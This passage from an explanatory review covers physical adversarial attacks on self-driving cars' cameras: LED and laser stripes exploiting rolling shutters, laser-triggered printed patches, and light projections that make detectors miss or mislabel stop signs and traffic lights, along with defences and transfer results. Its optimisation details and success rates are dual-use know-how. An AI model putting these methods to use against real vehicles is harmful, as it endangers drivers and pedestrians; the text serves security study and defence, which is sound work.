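Tracking the car mattered as much as knowing when a frame begins. Without tracking, GhostStripe2 did worse than GhostStripe1 in both columns, despite having access to the camera.

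The often-quoted figure of up to 97% comes from GhostStripe2's best drive, in which the recogniser gave the label the attacker chose in just over 97% of frames. The average was 83%, and the worst drive's rate was 57%. GhostStripe1's best result was 94%, but the attacker couldn't choose which wrong label the recogniser gave. When the attacker didn't have the recogniser's weights, GhostStripe2's average barely changed (82%), but GhostStripe1's rate for any wrong label fell to 73%.

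The stripes made the car's recogniser mislabel the sign but had almost no effect on the detector that found it. The detector's boxes overlapped by about 94% with those from the unlit sign, and the recogniser correctly labelled clean images cropped to the same boxes.

Horizontal stripes can recolour parts of a sign but can't change its outline, which may be why the triangular "yield" sign was hardest to alter. With a stationary camera 16 metres away, GhostStripe1 caused errors in 90% of frames of the stop sign and 55% of frames of the yield sign. Without the weights, the rate for the yield sign fell to zero. The possible false labels are also limited. A stop sign could be misread as a speed limit of 80 in every frame, but as an "end of no passing" sign in only 73%.

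The attack needs a short exposure, as expected from the stripe calculation. In a laboratory model of the road, it worked at every distance tested with exposures of 1/750 of a second or less, and up to the equivalent of 17.5 metres at 1/500. At 1/250, the recogniser never gave the chosen label. Guo and colleagues argue that cars need short exposures anyway to avoid motion blur, but they cite a general photography guide rather than measurements from cars.

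Bright daylight makes a camera shorten its exposure, which sharpens the stripes, but it also overwhelms the light from the LEDs. In the laboratory, the attack weakened as ambient light increased. The outdoor drives took place in daytime, but the paper gives no light level for them, so it is unclear how close conditions were to full sun.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, extended the tests to signs with a reflective coating. In brighter light, the attack weakened faster with distance on a reflective stop sign than on a matt one, whereas SLAP's projection had worked better on reflective material. The position of the LEDs may explain the difference, because they stood near the sign's lower edge and a reflective coating sends light back in a narrow range of directions.

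The stripes also transferred only partly to another recogniser, a ResNet model. GhostStripe2 lost much more of its success than GhostStripe1 did, probably because it had to produce one particular label and Guo and colleagues had optimised it for a narrow range of offsets. An attacker who doesn't know the recogniser would therefore gain less from access to the camera.

The same team also computed stripes to make the detector YOLOv5s miss the stop sign, but only in simulation and with access to the detector's weights. These stripes were less effective overall than those used against the recogniser, and they needed shorter distances and exposures. Hiding the sign seems to require sharper stripes than changing its label.

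### Laser light inside the lamp

A laser can also change a traffic light's apparent state without producing stripes. In a study for a 2024 workshop at the NDSS security conference, Bhupathiraju, Sato and colleagues shone a laser at the traffic light instead of the camera. The mirrors inside an incandescent traffic light that normally direct the bulb's light towards the road scattered the laser light, making the lamp appear to be on. The attack worked with visible and invisible light, whether the traffic light was on or off.

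The attack worked from up to 25 metres away. In a controlled test with movement, it caused green lights to be misread in 100% of cases and red lights in 86%. These rates count any misclassification, so they aren't comparable with Yan and colleagues' rates for changing red into green. They also apply only to incandescent lamps. An LED traffic light without the same mirrors might scatter much less light.

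This method doesn't require the attacker to know the camera's frame rate or exposure, because the false signal is steady light from the traffic light. For the same reason, a different camera shutter wouldn't stop it.

### Changing the shutter

A global shutter would remove the stripes. Flickering light could still brighten or tint a whole frame, but it couldn't create a pattern within it. Guo and colleagues recommend global shutters but note the extra cost to manufacturers.

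Yan and colleagues propose two changes to the rolling shutter that seem cheaper. In the first, the camera exposes its rows in random order. A flash still affects the same number of rows, but they are scattered across the image. If it affects 90 of 960 rows, a traffic light 60 rows tall would have only five or six coloured rows on average, instead of being covered completely. In the researchers' simulation the stripe breaks up, but they report no recognition rates for the resulting images.

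Random row order would probably cause problems with moving objects. In an ordinary rolling-shutter image, neighbouring rows record almost the same moment, so a passing car leans slightly. In random order, neighbouring rows could be up to 33 milliseconds apart, and the car's edges would look jagged. A detector trained on ordinary images might do worse on jagged ones, so this would have to be tested before anyone adopted the design.

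In the second proposal, each frame starts from a random row and then continues in the usual order. The stripe stays whole but jumps to a new height in every frame. In the 960-row example, it would completely cover the traffic light in about 3% of frames, and in about 0.1% of pairs of consecutive frames. Yan and colleagues didn't test this design. It should make a lasting false colour unlikely, but it would do little against Köhler and colleagues' attack, whose stripes cover the whole image whichever row the frame starts from.

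### Detecting and removing stripes

A car can also look for signs of an attack in the recogniser's labels. Guo and colleagues used entropy to measure how much the labels varied over 45 frames. The entropy is 0 if all 45 labels are the same and 1 bit if they are split evenly between two labels. An alarm sounds when the entropy is too high.

With the threshold set so that fewer than 0.2% of ordinary sequences cause false alarms, GhostStripe2 still escaped detection in 73% of drives and GhostStripe1 in 56%. A stricter threshold, with about 5% false alarms, reduced GhostStripe2's escape rate to 30%. This defence is best at catching unstable attacks, because a steady wrong label has an entropy of zero, the same as a correct one.

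The team's 2025 defence, GhostBuster, examines the image instead. Its detector compares each row of the cropped sign's colour channels with the rows above and below. At the border between two stripes, the colour changes in the same direction across nearly the whole width, while on a normal sign the changes usually follow the letters and curved or slanted edges. If rows with this uniform change take up more than a tenth of the crop's height, the detector reports an attack.

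On real road images, the fixed rule caught 95.9% of attacks and raised false alarms on 1.5% of clean signs. A small neural network trained for the same job caught every attack in simulated images but only 73.8% in real ones. The fixed rule probably did better because it relies on a property of the stripes that doesn't depend on the training images.

When the detector finds stripes, a second network, the restorer, redraws the sign without them. It learned from sets of striped and clean signs to convert one kind of image into the other. After restoration, the recogniser correctly labelled 70.8% of the attacked images it had previously misread. It also correctly labelled every clean image that the restorer had processed, so a false alarm from the detector should do little harm.

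The results were less reassuring over whole drives. With GhostBuster, the recogniser made no errors in 5.8% of drives and got fewer than 20% of frames wrong in 52.9%. In the other 47%, it still got at least 20% of frames wrong. The detector is therefore more useful than the restorer. If the detector flags a sign as unreliable, the car could alert the driver or consult a map, whereas a restored image may lead the car to accept a wrong label.

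Guo and colleagues didn't test GhostBuster against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could try fewer stripes, or stripes with gradual colour changes, though this might weaken the attack. The defence also needs a detected sign to examine, so it can't help if the stripes hide the sign completely. It probably wouldn't catch the laser stripe from *Rolling Colors* either, because that stripe is taller than the traffic light it covers and its borders fall outside the crop.

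## A printed patch that a laser switches on

The laser and LED stripes described so far have to cause the error by themselves. A stripe can do more if the scene already contains a printed patch designed to react to it. An ordinary patch affects every car that passes, but a patch that stays harmless until a laser reaches a particular camera lets the attacker choose which car to attack and when.

Liu, Liu and colleagues presented a patch of this kind in *L-HAWK* at a 2025 security conference. They used the same kind of patch and stripe to test hiding, creating and altering attacks on three detectors and altering attacks on eight recognisers. Few other light attacks allow such a direct comparison of detection and recognition.

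### The predecessor: a patch that reacts to blur

The idea of a triggered patch comes from *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024), which used sound as the trigger. Some cameras use motion sensors to stabilize their images, and sound of the right pitch makes those sensors register shaking that isn't happening. The camera then corrects for the false movement, which blurs the image. Zhu and colleagues computed a patch that had no effect in a sharp image but fooled the model in a blurred one.

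They also tested the sound without the patch. In the best 150 consecutive frames, the resulting blur hid a stop sign only 3.3% of the time, compared with 100% when the patch was present.

This method's weakness is its short range. With the sound source up to 5 metres from the camera, hiding attacks succeeded in 100% of frames and creating attacks in at least 98%. At 7 metres the rates fell to 70% and 48%.

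L-HAWK's abstract compares the attack's 91.9% success rate at 50 metres with 59% for TPatch at 7 metres. The 59% is the average of TPatch's 70% and 48% success rates at 7 metres, the worst distance tested. Up to 5 metres, TPatch did at least as well as L-HAWK. The laser extends the attacker's range, but there is no evidence that it makes a better trigger. The 50 metres is the distance from the laser to the car, and the patch was never more than 15 metres from the camera.

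### Computing the patch and the stripe in turn

In L-HAWK's threat model, the attacker puts the patch on a stop sign to hide the sign, or on a separate board for the other attacks. They then keep a laser aimed at the approaching car's camera. To prepare, they need the same model of camera as the car's, and the main results also depend on the attacker having the weights of the detector or recogniser.

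Two loss functions cover all the attacks on detectors. With $p_{\text{obj}}$ for the model's estimate that a box contains an object and $p_t$ for the probability of the label $t$, they are

$$\ell_{\text{hide}} = -\log\big(1-\max(p_{\text{obj}}\,p_t)\big), \qquad \ell_{\text{create}} = -\log(p_{\text{obj}}\,p_t) + \phi\,\ell_{\text{box}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{box}}$ penalises a box in the wrong place and $\phi$ sets its weight. If both probabilities are 0.9 for the strongest stop-sign box, their product is 0.81 and $\ell_{\text{hide}}$ is 1.66. If the patch lowers the product to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.11. Only the strongest box counts at each step, whereas SLAP added up all the boxes.

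A hiding attack applies $\ell_{\text{hide}}$ to the image with the stripe and $\ell_{\text{create}}$ to the image without it, so that the detector still finds the sign when the laser is off. A creating attack swaps the two. An altering attack uses $\ell_{\text{create}}$ both times with different labels, such as "person" with the laser off and "stop sign" with it on. Calling this last patch "harmless" when the laser is off is questionable, because it is meant to make every passing car's detector find a person there.

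For recognisers, the program raises the probability of the attacker's label when the stripe is present and lowers it when the stripe is absent. In both tasks, further terms in the objective keep the patch smooth, limit it to printable colours and make it resemble a chosen picture.

The stripe's brightness depends on the laser's strength, distance and angle, and on the ambient light. A patch that reacts to one brightness may not react to another. Liu and colleagues therefore optimise the patch and the stripe in turn:

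1. The program draws stripes at random from a range of conditions and adjusts the patch to work with them.
2. It keeps the patch fixed and looks for the conditions in which it works best.
3. It widens those conditions into a new range and starts again. A best distance of 30 metres becomes 25 to 35 metres, for example, and 1,000 lux becomes 800 to 1,200.

The random draws serve the same purpose as expectation over transformation, but their range shifts as the patch improves. Removing the widening in the third step lowered the average success rate from 94.4% to 59.4%. The search only finds conditions that suit the patch, because the attacker can't control the ambient light. If the weather differs from those conditions, the attacker has to compensate with the laser.

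The simulated stripe also has to look like a real one. Laser light scatters inside the lens and leaves irregular marks, such as ripples, which Yan and colleagues had imitated with random specks in *Rolling Colors*. Liu and colleagues measured the marks instead, much as Sato and colleagues had measured infrared speckle. They averaged $n$ frames with the laser on ($I'$) and $n$ with it off ($I$), and took the difference in each colour channel:

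$$\eta = \frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} I'_i - \sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\right|$$

They took these frames against a dark background, since on a bright one the channels would saturate and hide part of the laser's contribution.

The measured marks made the largest difference. Optimising only the patch, as TPatch does, succeeded in 15.2% of digital tests with a laser stripe. Optimising the stripe as well raised this to 41.8%, and adding the measured marks raised it to 94.4%. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues call this a more than fivefold improvement over TPatch. That is misleading, because Zhu and colleagues designed TPatch for blur. With its own trigger, TPatch succeeded in 88.4% of digital hiding attacks, 91.9% of creating attacks and 85.7% of altering attacks on recognisers.

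### Digital results for both tasks

In the digital tests, Liu and colleagues added the patch and a green stripe to existing photographs. They tested the detectors Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 on street scenes, along with eight general recognisers trained on ImageNet. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the attacker's result with the stripe and the harmless result without it, a stricter standard than in most of the studies above.

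Against detectors, hiding attacks succeeded 95.3% of the time, creating attacks 94.9% and altering attacks 96.9%. Against recognisers, attacks that altered labels succeeded 83.1% of the time. These four figures average 92.6%. The paper's headline digital average of 94.4% comes from a smaller test with one detector and one recogniser.

The gap of about 12 to 14 points does not show that recognisers are more robust. The detectors choose from 80 labels and the recognisers from 1,000, so producing one particular label should be harder in a recogniser. The patch was 48 pixels square for both tasks, but the images differed in size and content. Success rates also varied widely among the recognisers, with more than 94% on the VGG models and 73.4% on MobileNet.

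The attack's success depended at least as much on the label as on the task. It made the recogniser Inception-v3 output "traffic light" in over 98% of cases, but "plow" in only 13%. Among the objects tested on detectors, a person was the hardest to hide and the easiest to create, possibly because the detectors need less evidence to find a person. Attempts to change Faster R-CNN's output from "motorcycle" to "stop sign" succeeded in 1% of cases.

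### The best 50 frames of a drive

For the physical tests, Liu and colleagues printed patches 60 centimetres square and filmed them. They report each attack's success rate over its best run of consecutive frames. For example, an attack that works only in frames 101 to 140 of a 300-frame video would score 80% over its best run of 50 frames, although it works in only 13% of the video.

In tests with a parked car and four cameras, the paper reports average success rates over the best 150 frames of 99.8% for hiding, 88.4% for creating and 90.3% for altering. These averages include the control videos with the laser off, where success means that the patch had no unwanted effect. For the videos with the laser on, the paper's table gives averages of 99.6%, 79.0% and 84.4%.

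The researchers then drove towards the patch at 5 kilometres an hour, from 15 metres away to 1 metre. The table gives the results with the laser on and each patch tested on the detector it was computed for.

| Detector | Hiding, best 50 | Hiding, best 150 | Creating, best 50 | Creating, best 150 | Altering, best 50 | Altering, best 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 96.7% | 50% | 16.7% | 6% | 2% |
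| YOLOv3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 45.3% | 100% | 68% |
| YOLOv5 | 100% | 97.3% | 100% | 71.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Average | 100% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 44.4% | 68.7% | 34.4% |

The headline rates for a moving car, 100%, 83.3% and 68.7%, are averages for the best 50 frames, which last less than two seconds. Over 150 frames, the success rate for hiding barely declines, while the rates for creating and altering fall by about half. The averages also obscure a near-total failure on Faster R-CNN, where altering worked in only three of its best 150 frames.

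At higher speeds the video was too short for this measure, so Liu and colleagues counted every frame. At 10 kilometres an hour, hiding succeeded in 100% of frames, creating in 85% and altering in 69%. At 50 kilometres an hour, the rates were 84%, 52% and 32%, each based on only 25 frames.

They attribute the decline to the difficulty of keeping the laser on a fast-moving lens. In a separate test at 20 kilometres an hour, the laser hit the lens 65% of the time. But the hiding attack succeeded in all 75 frames at that speed. Either the aim was much better in those drives, or the detector also missed the sign in frames without a stripe.

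The ranking of the attacks might be reversed on a real car. Wang and colleagues point out that commercial cars' memory for signs makes hiding harder but creating easier, because the car has to register a false sign only once. If we assume ten independent chances, the same simplification as in the SLAP example, hiding at the 50-kilometre rates would succeed all ten times with a probability of $0.84^{10}$, or 17%. Creating would succeed at least once with a probability of $1-0.48^{10}$, or 99.9%.

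The patch's short range makes hiding harder still. In the parked tests, a creating attack had almost no effect when the patch was more than 12 metres away, the distance at which it covered about 31 by 31 pixels. If hiding has a similar limit, a car that registered the stop sign from 30 metres would have it in memory before the patch could work.

Liu and colleagues also tested the three attacks on a small robot programmed to stop at stop signs. They had no access to its detector's internals and report an average success rate above 80%. The test shows that a wrong detection can lead to a wrong action, but the robot lacks the sign memory that Wang and colleagues found in commercial cars.

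### Strong light hides objects but spoils new ones

The same light affects hiding a sign and creating one differently. An attacker hides a sign by removing or distorting the features the detector uses to recognise it, and a bright stripe helps with that whatever the patch looks like. Creating a sign requires the detector to respond to the pattern on the patch, so the pattern must still be visible under the stripe.

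If two neighbouring areas of a patch have green values of 60 and 140, a green stripe that adds 100 raises them to 160 and 240 and preserves the difference of 80. A stripe that adds 200 would push both past the maximum of 255, so both become 255 and the pattern disappears from the green channel. A very weak stripe also fails, because the image hardly differs from the one in which the patch is meant to do nothing.

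The measurements fit this account. When Liu and colleagues tried three laser strengths on a parked car, the creating attack succeeded in 60% of frames at the lowest strength, 78% at the middle and 64% at the highest. The phone camera recorded an especially bright stripe, and with that camera hiding succeeded in at least 98% of frames with every detector, while creating succeeded in only 23% with YOLOv3 and 44% with YOLOv5. Creating succeeded in 100% of frames with Faster R-CNN, an exception that brightness alone can't explain.

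The success rate of creating attacks depended more on the laser's angle than on its distance, again because of brightness. Success fell only from 70% to 63% as the laser moved from 10 to 30 metres away. The rate was 76% with the laser straight ahead, 87% at 15 degrees to the side and 35% at 45 degrees, where little light reached the sensor.

Ambient light had less effect than in most object-side attacks. In moving tests at about 120, 760 and 2,240 lux, the overall averages were 98.7% for hiding, 62.1% for creating and 50.4% for altering. Liu and colleagues report no clear loss in brighter conditions, but they didn't test anything close to full sun.

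### Green stripes and red stripes

In a further digital test, Liu and colleagues compared green and red stripes on YOLOv5 and the recogniser ResNet-50.

| Attack | Model | Green stripe | Red stripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a stop sign | YOLOv5 | 97.6% | 90.8% |
| Creating a stop sign | YOLOv5 | 95.5% | 100% |
| Changing a person into a stop sign | YOLOv5 | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| Changing the label to "traffic light" | ResNet-50 | 85.0% | 86.1% |

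Green light hides a stop sign more easily and red light creates one more easily, but colour barely changes the recogniser's result. Liu and colleagues suggest that the detector associates red with stop signs. This is plausible for the first two rows, particularly because the light goes straight into the lens, so the sign's red paint doesn't limit it.

The third row doesn't fit this explanation. If red made the detector more likely to detect a stop sign, it should also help to make the detector misclassify a person as one, but green worked better. The patch also changed with the colour, because the patch and stripe had to suit each other, so a difference of about five points could come from one patch being better than another. To test the explanation, the researchers would need several patches for each colour and some target objects that aren't red.

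The recogniser's near-identical rates don't show that recognisers ignore colour either, because its target was a traffic light, which can be red or green. The two stripes might have produced different results if the target had been "stop sign".

### When the stripe covers only part of the patch

The stripe has to fall on the patch. In the digital tests it spanned the full width of the image, so only its height mattered. When it covered the whole patch, creating attacks on YOLOv5 succeeded in 95.5% of cases and altering attacks on ResNet-50 in 85.0%. With partial coverage, these rates dropped to 42% and 32.1%, and success fell further as the stripe covered less of the patch.

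Poor alignment therefore cuts the attack's success by more than half on both tasks, and by similar amounts. The two averages combine many partial positions, so they don't show whether a detector tolerates a missing lower edge, for example, better than a recogniser does.

As in *Rolling Colors*, the stripe would be unlikely to align well with the patch by chance. In a 720-row image, a 50-row stripe has 671 possible positions, and only three of them fully cover a 48-row patch. Liu and colleagues note that a taller stripe would hit the patch more often, but could also disrupt the detection of everything else and lead the car to disable its self-driving functions.

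### The missing test without a patch

Zhu and colleagues showed that blur without a patch almost never hid the stop sign. Liu and colleagues report no equivalent test of the laser stripe alone. This is a serious gap for hiding attacks because Köhler and colleagues had hidden many objects with stripes alone, and the stripe in *Rolling Colors* often made detectors miss a traffic light.

The stripe may therefore account for some of the success attributed to the patch. In the moving tests, patches designed to hide a sign from one detector worked on the other two in 68% to 100% of their best 50 frames. Patches designed to create a sign transferred poorly in five of the six combinations, with rates of 0% to 26%. One would expect this difference if a bright stripe damaged the image of the sign for every detector, while creating a sign needed a pattern suited to a particular model. A patch stuck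 over part of the sign could have the same effect as the stripe, as Zhu and colleagues suggest for their own high transfer rates.

The physical test on recognisers has the same gap. Liu and colleagues placed a patch beside a computer mouse indoors. Three recognisers labelled the scene correctly with the laser off and as a traffic light with it on, in all of the best 150 frames. The researchers suggest that the laser's green stripe both spoiled the mouse's features and resembled a traffic light. If so, the stripe might have changed the label without any patch.

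### Transfer within each task

For detectors, Liu and colleagues computed each patch on one model and tested it on the others. The digital results depend heavily on the attack and on the direction of transfer.

| Patch made for | Tested on | Hiding | Creating | Altering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | 59.3% | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 | 27.4% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | 56.3% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
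| YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | 97.6% | 72.4% | 21.9% |
| YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | 89.0% | 10.4% | 48.0% |
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 | 63.6% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

A patch that makes Faster R-CNN detect a nonexistent object usually works on the YOLO models too, but one made for a YOLO model rarely works on Faster R-CNN. For hiding objects, the YOLOv5 patch transferred to Faster R-CNN far better than the Faster R-CNN patch did to YOLOv5. An attacker who doesn't know the target model therefore can't rely on one surrogate for both creating and hiding objects. Liu and colleagues expect patches to transfer more easily between models of similar design, and TPatch's digital results support this, with transfer success averaging 86% between the two YOLO models and 49% between them and Faster R-CNN.

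For recognisers, Liu and colleagues computed patches on groups of three related models. Patches made for three VGG models fooled five unrelated recognisers in 48% of cases on average, and patches made for three ResNet models did so in 40%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for detectors, because each detector patch had only one source model.

All of this is cross-model transfer. Neither study tested a patch made for a detector on a recogniser, or the reverse. Zhu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this would work well. A recogniser combines features from the whole image into one answer, so a patch can influence that answer from almost anywhere. A detector makes many local predictions, and a patch mainly affects those near it. A patch made for a recogniser therefore does not have to produce a box in the right place.

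### Shining coloured light on the patch

The attacker has to hit a particular lens with the laser at the right time and own a matching camera. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids both requirements by shining coloured light on the patch itself. A related design, *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), marks the sign with fluorescent ink that is invisible until ultraviolet light reaches it.

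The colour of the light determines which error the patch causes. In digital tests on traffic-sign detectors, one colour made the detector mislabel the sign and another made it miss the sign. On recognisers, each of two colours produced a different wrong label. An attack counted as fully successful only if the patch produced both results and had no effect under normal light. The full success rate was 72% to 86% across three detectors and 62% to 96% across five recognisers.

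As with L-HAWK, the ranges for the two tasks overlap, and the differences between models are larger than any consistent difference between the tasks. Jiang and colleagues also used a separate loss for each task, so their results don't test cross-task transfer either. The trigger is simpler but gives the attacker less control, because anyone can see coloured light on a sign and every camera that films the lit patch records the same change.

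### Detecting the patch or resisting it

Liu and colleagues tested two ways of making a model more resistant. They measured how much each one lowered mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds and labels ordinary objects.

| Defence | Attack success | Detector's precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 45.4 |
| Adversarial training | 41.6% | 34.5 |
| Altering the input image | 68.6% | 28.8 |

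Adversarial training more than halved the attack's success, but the detector lost about a quarter of its precision. Preprocessing the image with a method meant to remove adversarial patterns lowered precision more than adversarial training did and gave less protection. Neither defense looks acceptable for a car. The paper doesn't report whether the researchers recomputed the patch for the retrained model, which matters because retraining alone can stop a pattern made for the old weights, as the SLAP tests showed.

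SentiNet, PatchGuard and PatchCleanser, which look for adversarial patches, did much better. They detected the patch in 99% to 100% of cases with the laser on, but in less than 5% with it off. An inspection without the laser would therefore miss the patch, but the targeted car could detect it during the attack. SentiNet looks for small, influential regions like L-HAWK's patch, and it had failed against SLAP, whose pattern covers the whole sign.

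Liu and colleagues object that these programs need too much computation to run in real time. They also give no false-alarm rates for scenes without a patch, which matter more for a car that passes thousands of harmless signs and posters. PatchCleanser also wrongly certified many ordinary traffic signs in Sato and colleagues' tests.

The shutter changes proposed in *Rolling Colors* would scatter the stripe or move it from frame to frame, but Liu and colleagues didn't test them against L-HAWK. They also recommend lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to limit the harm. It could still detect a vehicle or pedestrian that the camera had missed. It would be less useful against a false stop sign because the patch, unlike a projected phantom, is on a solid board at the right distance.

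## Light patterns made for one task and tested on another

VIPA's projections worked on three recognisers, and some of L-HAWK's patches fooled detectors they were not made for. Neither team tested a pattern made for a recogniser on a detector, or the reverse. Lovisotto and colleagues tested both by running each video of the stop sign under projection through all four of their models, two detectors and two recognisers.

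The table gives the share of frames in which each model missed the sign at 120 lux, the light level at which the attack worked best.

| Projection made for | YOLOv3 | Mask-RCNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (detector) | 100.0% | 73.4% | 0.0% | 21.5% |
| Mask-RCNN (detector) | 98.7% | 97.1% | 0.0% | 15.5% |
| Gtsrb-CNN (recogniser) | 40.5% | 37.0% | 99.9% | 51.4% |
| Lisa-CNN (recogniser) | 29.4% | 28.1% | 6.8% | 100.0% |

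Projections made for detectors fooled the recognisers in 9% of frames on average, while projections made for recognisers fooled the detectors in 34%. On these figures alone, attacks on recognition seem to transfer to detection much better than the reverse.

Transfer between models that do the same task averaged 86% for the detectors but only 29% for the recognisers. At least in dim light, a projection made for a recogniser was slightly more likely to fool a detector than to fool the other recogniser. The projection made for Lisa-CNN hid the sign from both detectors about four times as often as it fooled Gtsrb-CNN.

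### The direction reverses in brighter light

Lovisotto and colleagues computed new projections for each of their five light levels and repeated the whole comparison. The next table shows their average results for each type of transfer.

| Ambient light (lux) | Detector to recogniser | Recogniser to detector | Detector to detector | Recogniser to recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 9% | 34% | 86% | 29% |
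| 180 | 22% | 6% | 50% | 25% |
| 300 | 4% | 3% | 18% | 26% |
| 440 | 39% | 1% | 3% | 31% |
| 600 | 17% | under 1% | under 1% | 7% |

At 120 lux, projections made for recognisers transferred better to detectors than projections made for detectors did to recognisers. At 180 lux the reverse was true, and at 300 lux almost nothing transferred in either direction. The gap in the first table therefore can't be caused by a general property of the two tasks.

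Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that attackers do better by computing a pattern on a more complex model, because Mask-RCNN's projections worked better on YOLOv3 than the reverse, and Gtsrb-CNN's worked better on Lisa-CNN than the reverse. But part of the difference between the detectors arises because YOLOv3 was easier to fool. At 300 lux, Mask-RCNN's projection fooled YOLOv3 in 32% of frames, while YOLOv3's fooled Mask-RCNN in only 3.6%, but these rates are about a third and a quarter of what each target's own projection achieved. At 180 lux, the detectors do support the researchers' explanation, with 96.3% from Mask-RCNN to YOLOv3 and 4.0% in the other direction, but the recognisers contradict it, because Lisa-CNN's projection transferred better than Gtsrb-CNN's.

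### Errors that may have another cause

The high detector-to-recogniser rates at 440 and 600 lux are odd, because the projector changes the sign's colours less in brighter light. At 440 lux, Gtsrb-CNN missed the sign in 43.7% of frames under the pattern made for it, 41.1% under Mask-RCNN's and 40.3% under YOLOv3's. If the patterns caused these errors, the one made for Gtsrb-CNN was barely more effective than the other two. More likely, something common to all three videos caused the errors.

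At 600 lux, the projection made for YOLOv3 fooled Gtsrb-CNN in 32.5% of frames, while the one made for Gtsrb-CNN fooled it in 7.2%. Lisa-CNN misclassified 27.4% of frames in the YOLOv3 video, compared with about 5% in the Mask-RCNN and Gtsrb-CNN videos. Each projection was filmed separately, so the camera may have spent longer at difficult distances or angles in the YOLOv3 video. A recording with the projector off would show how many errors occur without the attack, but the paper reports this baseline only for 180 lux.

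Lovisotto and colleagues retrained four recognisers for their defence tests, and under the projections made for detectors, all four missed the sign in 0.0% of frames at every light level. They received the same videos as the original networks, so the sign must have been readable in the crops. The original networks' errors in bright light therefore depended on their weights, perhaps because their training data was limited. A network that labelled too many images "stop" would also score 0.0%, but the retrained ones labelled about 96% to 98% of ordinary test images correctly.

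The same result weakens the evidence for detector-to-recogniser transfer in dim light. At 120 lux, this transfer occurred only with the original Lisa-CNN and disappeared after retraining. The researchers didn't retrain the detectors, so there is no similar check on recogniser-to-detector transfer.

### Google's detector as a common target

Lovisotto and colleagues also sent frames to Google Vision, a commercial service that, like a detector, returns boxes with labels and confidence scores. They had no access to its internals and computed no projection for it, so it is a useful common target for patterns made for either task.

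As the ambient light rose from 120 to 600 lux, projections made for detectors hid the sign from Google Vision in 100%, 95%, 69%, 34% and 20% of the tested frames. Projections made for recognisers hid it in 75%, 35%, 36%, 30% and 18%. The projections made for detectors did better at every light level, so a pattern seems to transfer better to a model that does the same task. This comparison keeps the target and its threshold fixed, unlike the one between YOLOv3 and the recognisers.

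The difference is clear only up to 300 lux. At 600 lux all four projections gave similar results, including the ones that barely affected any other model. Google Vision would probably have missed the sign in many of those frames even without the projection. The researchers tested only one frame per second and left out frames filmed from more than 6 metres away, where the service often missed the sign even with nothing projected on it. Each percentage is based on at most 262 frames, and some on fewer than 115.

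The sign counted as found if Google Vision gave it a confidence above 0.01, whereas Mask-RCNN had to reach 0.6. The low threshold makes the 100% result at 120 lux more impressive, since even a very uncertain stop-sign box would have counted against the attack. Because the thresholds differ, Google Vision's rates aren't comparable with those of the other detectors.

### What else differs between the models

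The thresholds also complicate the comparison between tasks. Suppose a projection lowers every model's stop-sign score from 0.95 to 0.55. Only Mask-RCNN, which has the highest threshold, would miss the sign. Its attack success rate would be 100% and the others' 0%, even though the light lowered every score equally.

The models also receive the sign at different sizes. The detectors get the whole scene reduced to 416 by 416 pixels, where a distant sign may be only 25 pixels across. The recognisers get a crop of 32 by 32 pixels that the sign nearly fills at any distance. A projection has 25 coloured cells in each direction, so each cell covers about 1.3 pixels in the crop. In the detector's image, a cell covers one pixel on a sign 25 pixels across and 3.6 pixels on a sign 90 pixels across.

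Fine detail that works on a nearby sign in the detector's image could therefore blur in the crop. A pattern made for a recogniser has to work at low resolution, and its coarse features would survive in a larger image. This difference in resolution could produce the gap at 120 lux even if finding and naming a sign were equally easy to disrupt, though it wouldn't explain why the gap reverses at 180 lux.

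Using hand-marked crops for the recognisers also leaves out a source of error, because a detector's box might be too wide or off-centre. A slightly shifted crop could weaken the projection's effect or make the recogniser's errors worse, and the videos can't show which.

The training data also differs. The detectors were trained to find everyday objects in photographs, while the recognisers were trained to distinguish road signs. If the lit stop sign doesn't resemble any other sign in a recogniser's training data, "stop" may still score highest.

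The comparison covers two models for each task, one stop sign, and one projection per model at each light level. Recomputing a projection from a different starting point might give a pattern with a different transfer rate. A fair test would train a detector and a recogniser, built on the same kind of network, on the same signs. It would then compute several projections for each model and run both models on the same frames, with the detector supplying the recogniser's crops.

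### Colour, outline and surroundings

The models may also use different visual cues. Mask-RCNN, for example, uses the sign's outline. A detector can also use the post and the road around the sign, most of which a tight crop removes. Both cues should make detectors harder to fool with a pattern made for another model. This fits the results from 180 to 440 lux, where the recognisers failed more often, but not those at 120 lux. The results also can't isolate the effect of colour, because every projection changed colours and inner edges together.

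More recent evidence comes from image classification. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the long-held belief that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture. That belief came from a test using images that combined one object's shape with another's surface, in which the networks tended to follow the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue that the test was unfair because the texture filled the background as well as the object and often included colours and bits of outline.

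They removed one cue at a time instead and measured how much accuracy remained. To disturb the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, the parts and contours within an object. To reduce texture, they smoothed the surfaces while keeping the main edges. The table shows accuracy as a share of each viewer's accuracy on the original pictures.

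| Viewer | Overall shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet50, modern training | not given here | 62% | not given here |
| ConvNeXtV2 | not given here | 65% | not given here |
| People | not given here | 76% | not given here |

With basic training, ResNet50 relied far more on local shape than on overall outline or texture. Better training more than doubled the accuracy it kept when local shape was broken up, so this reliance isn't fixed by the network's design.

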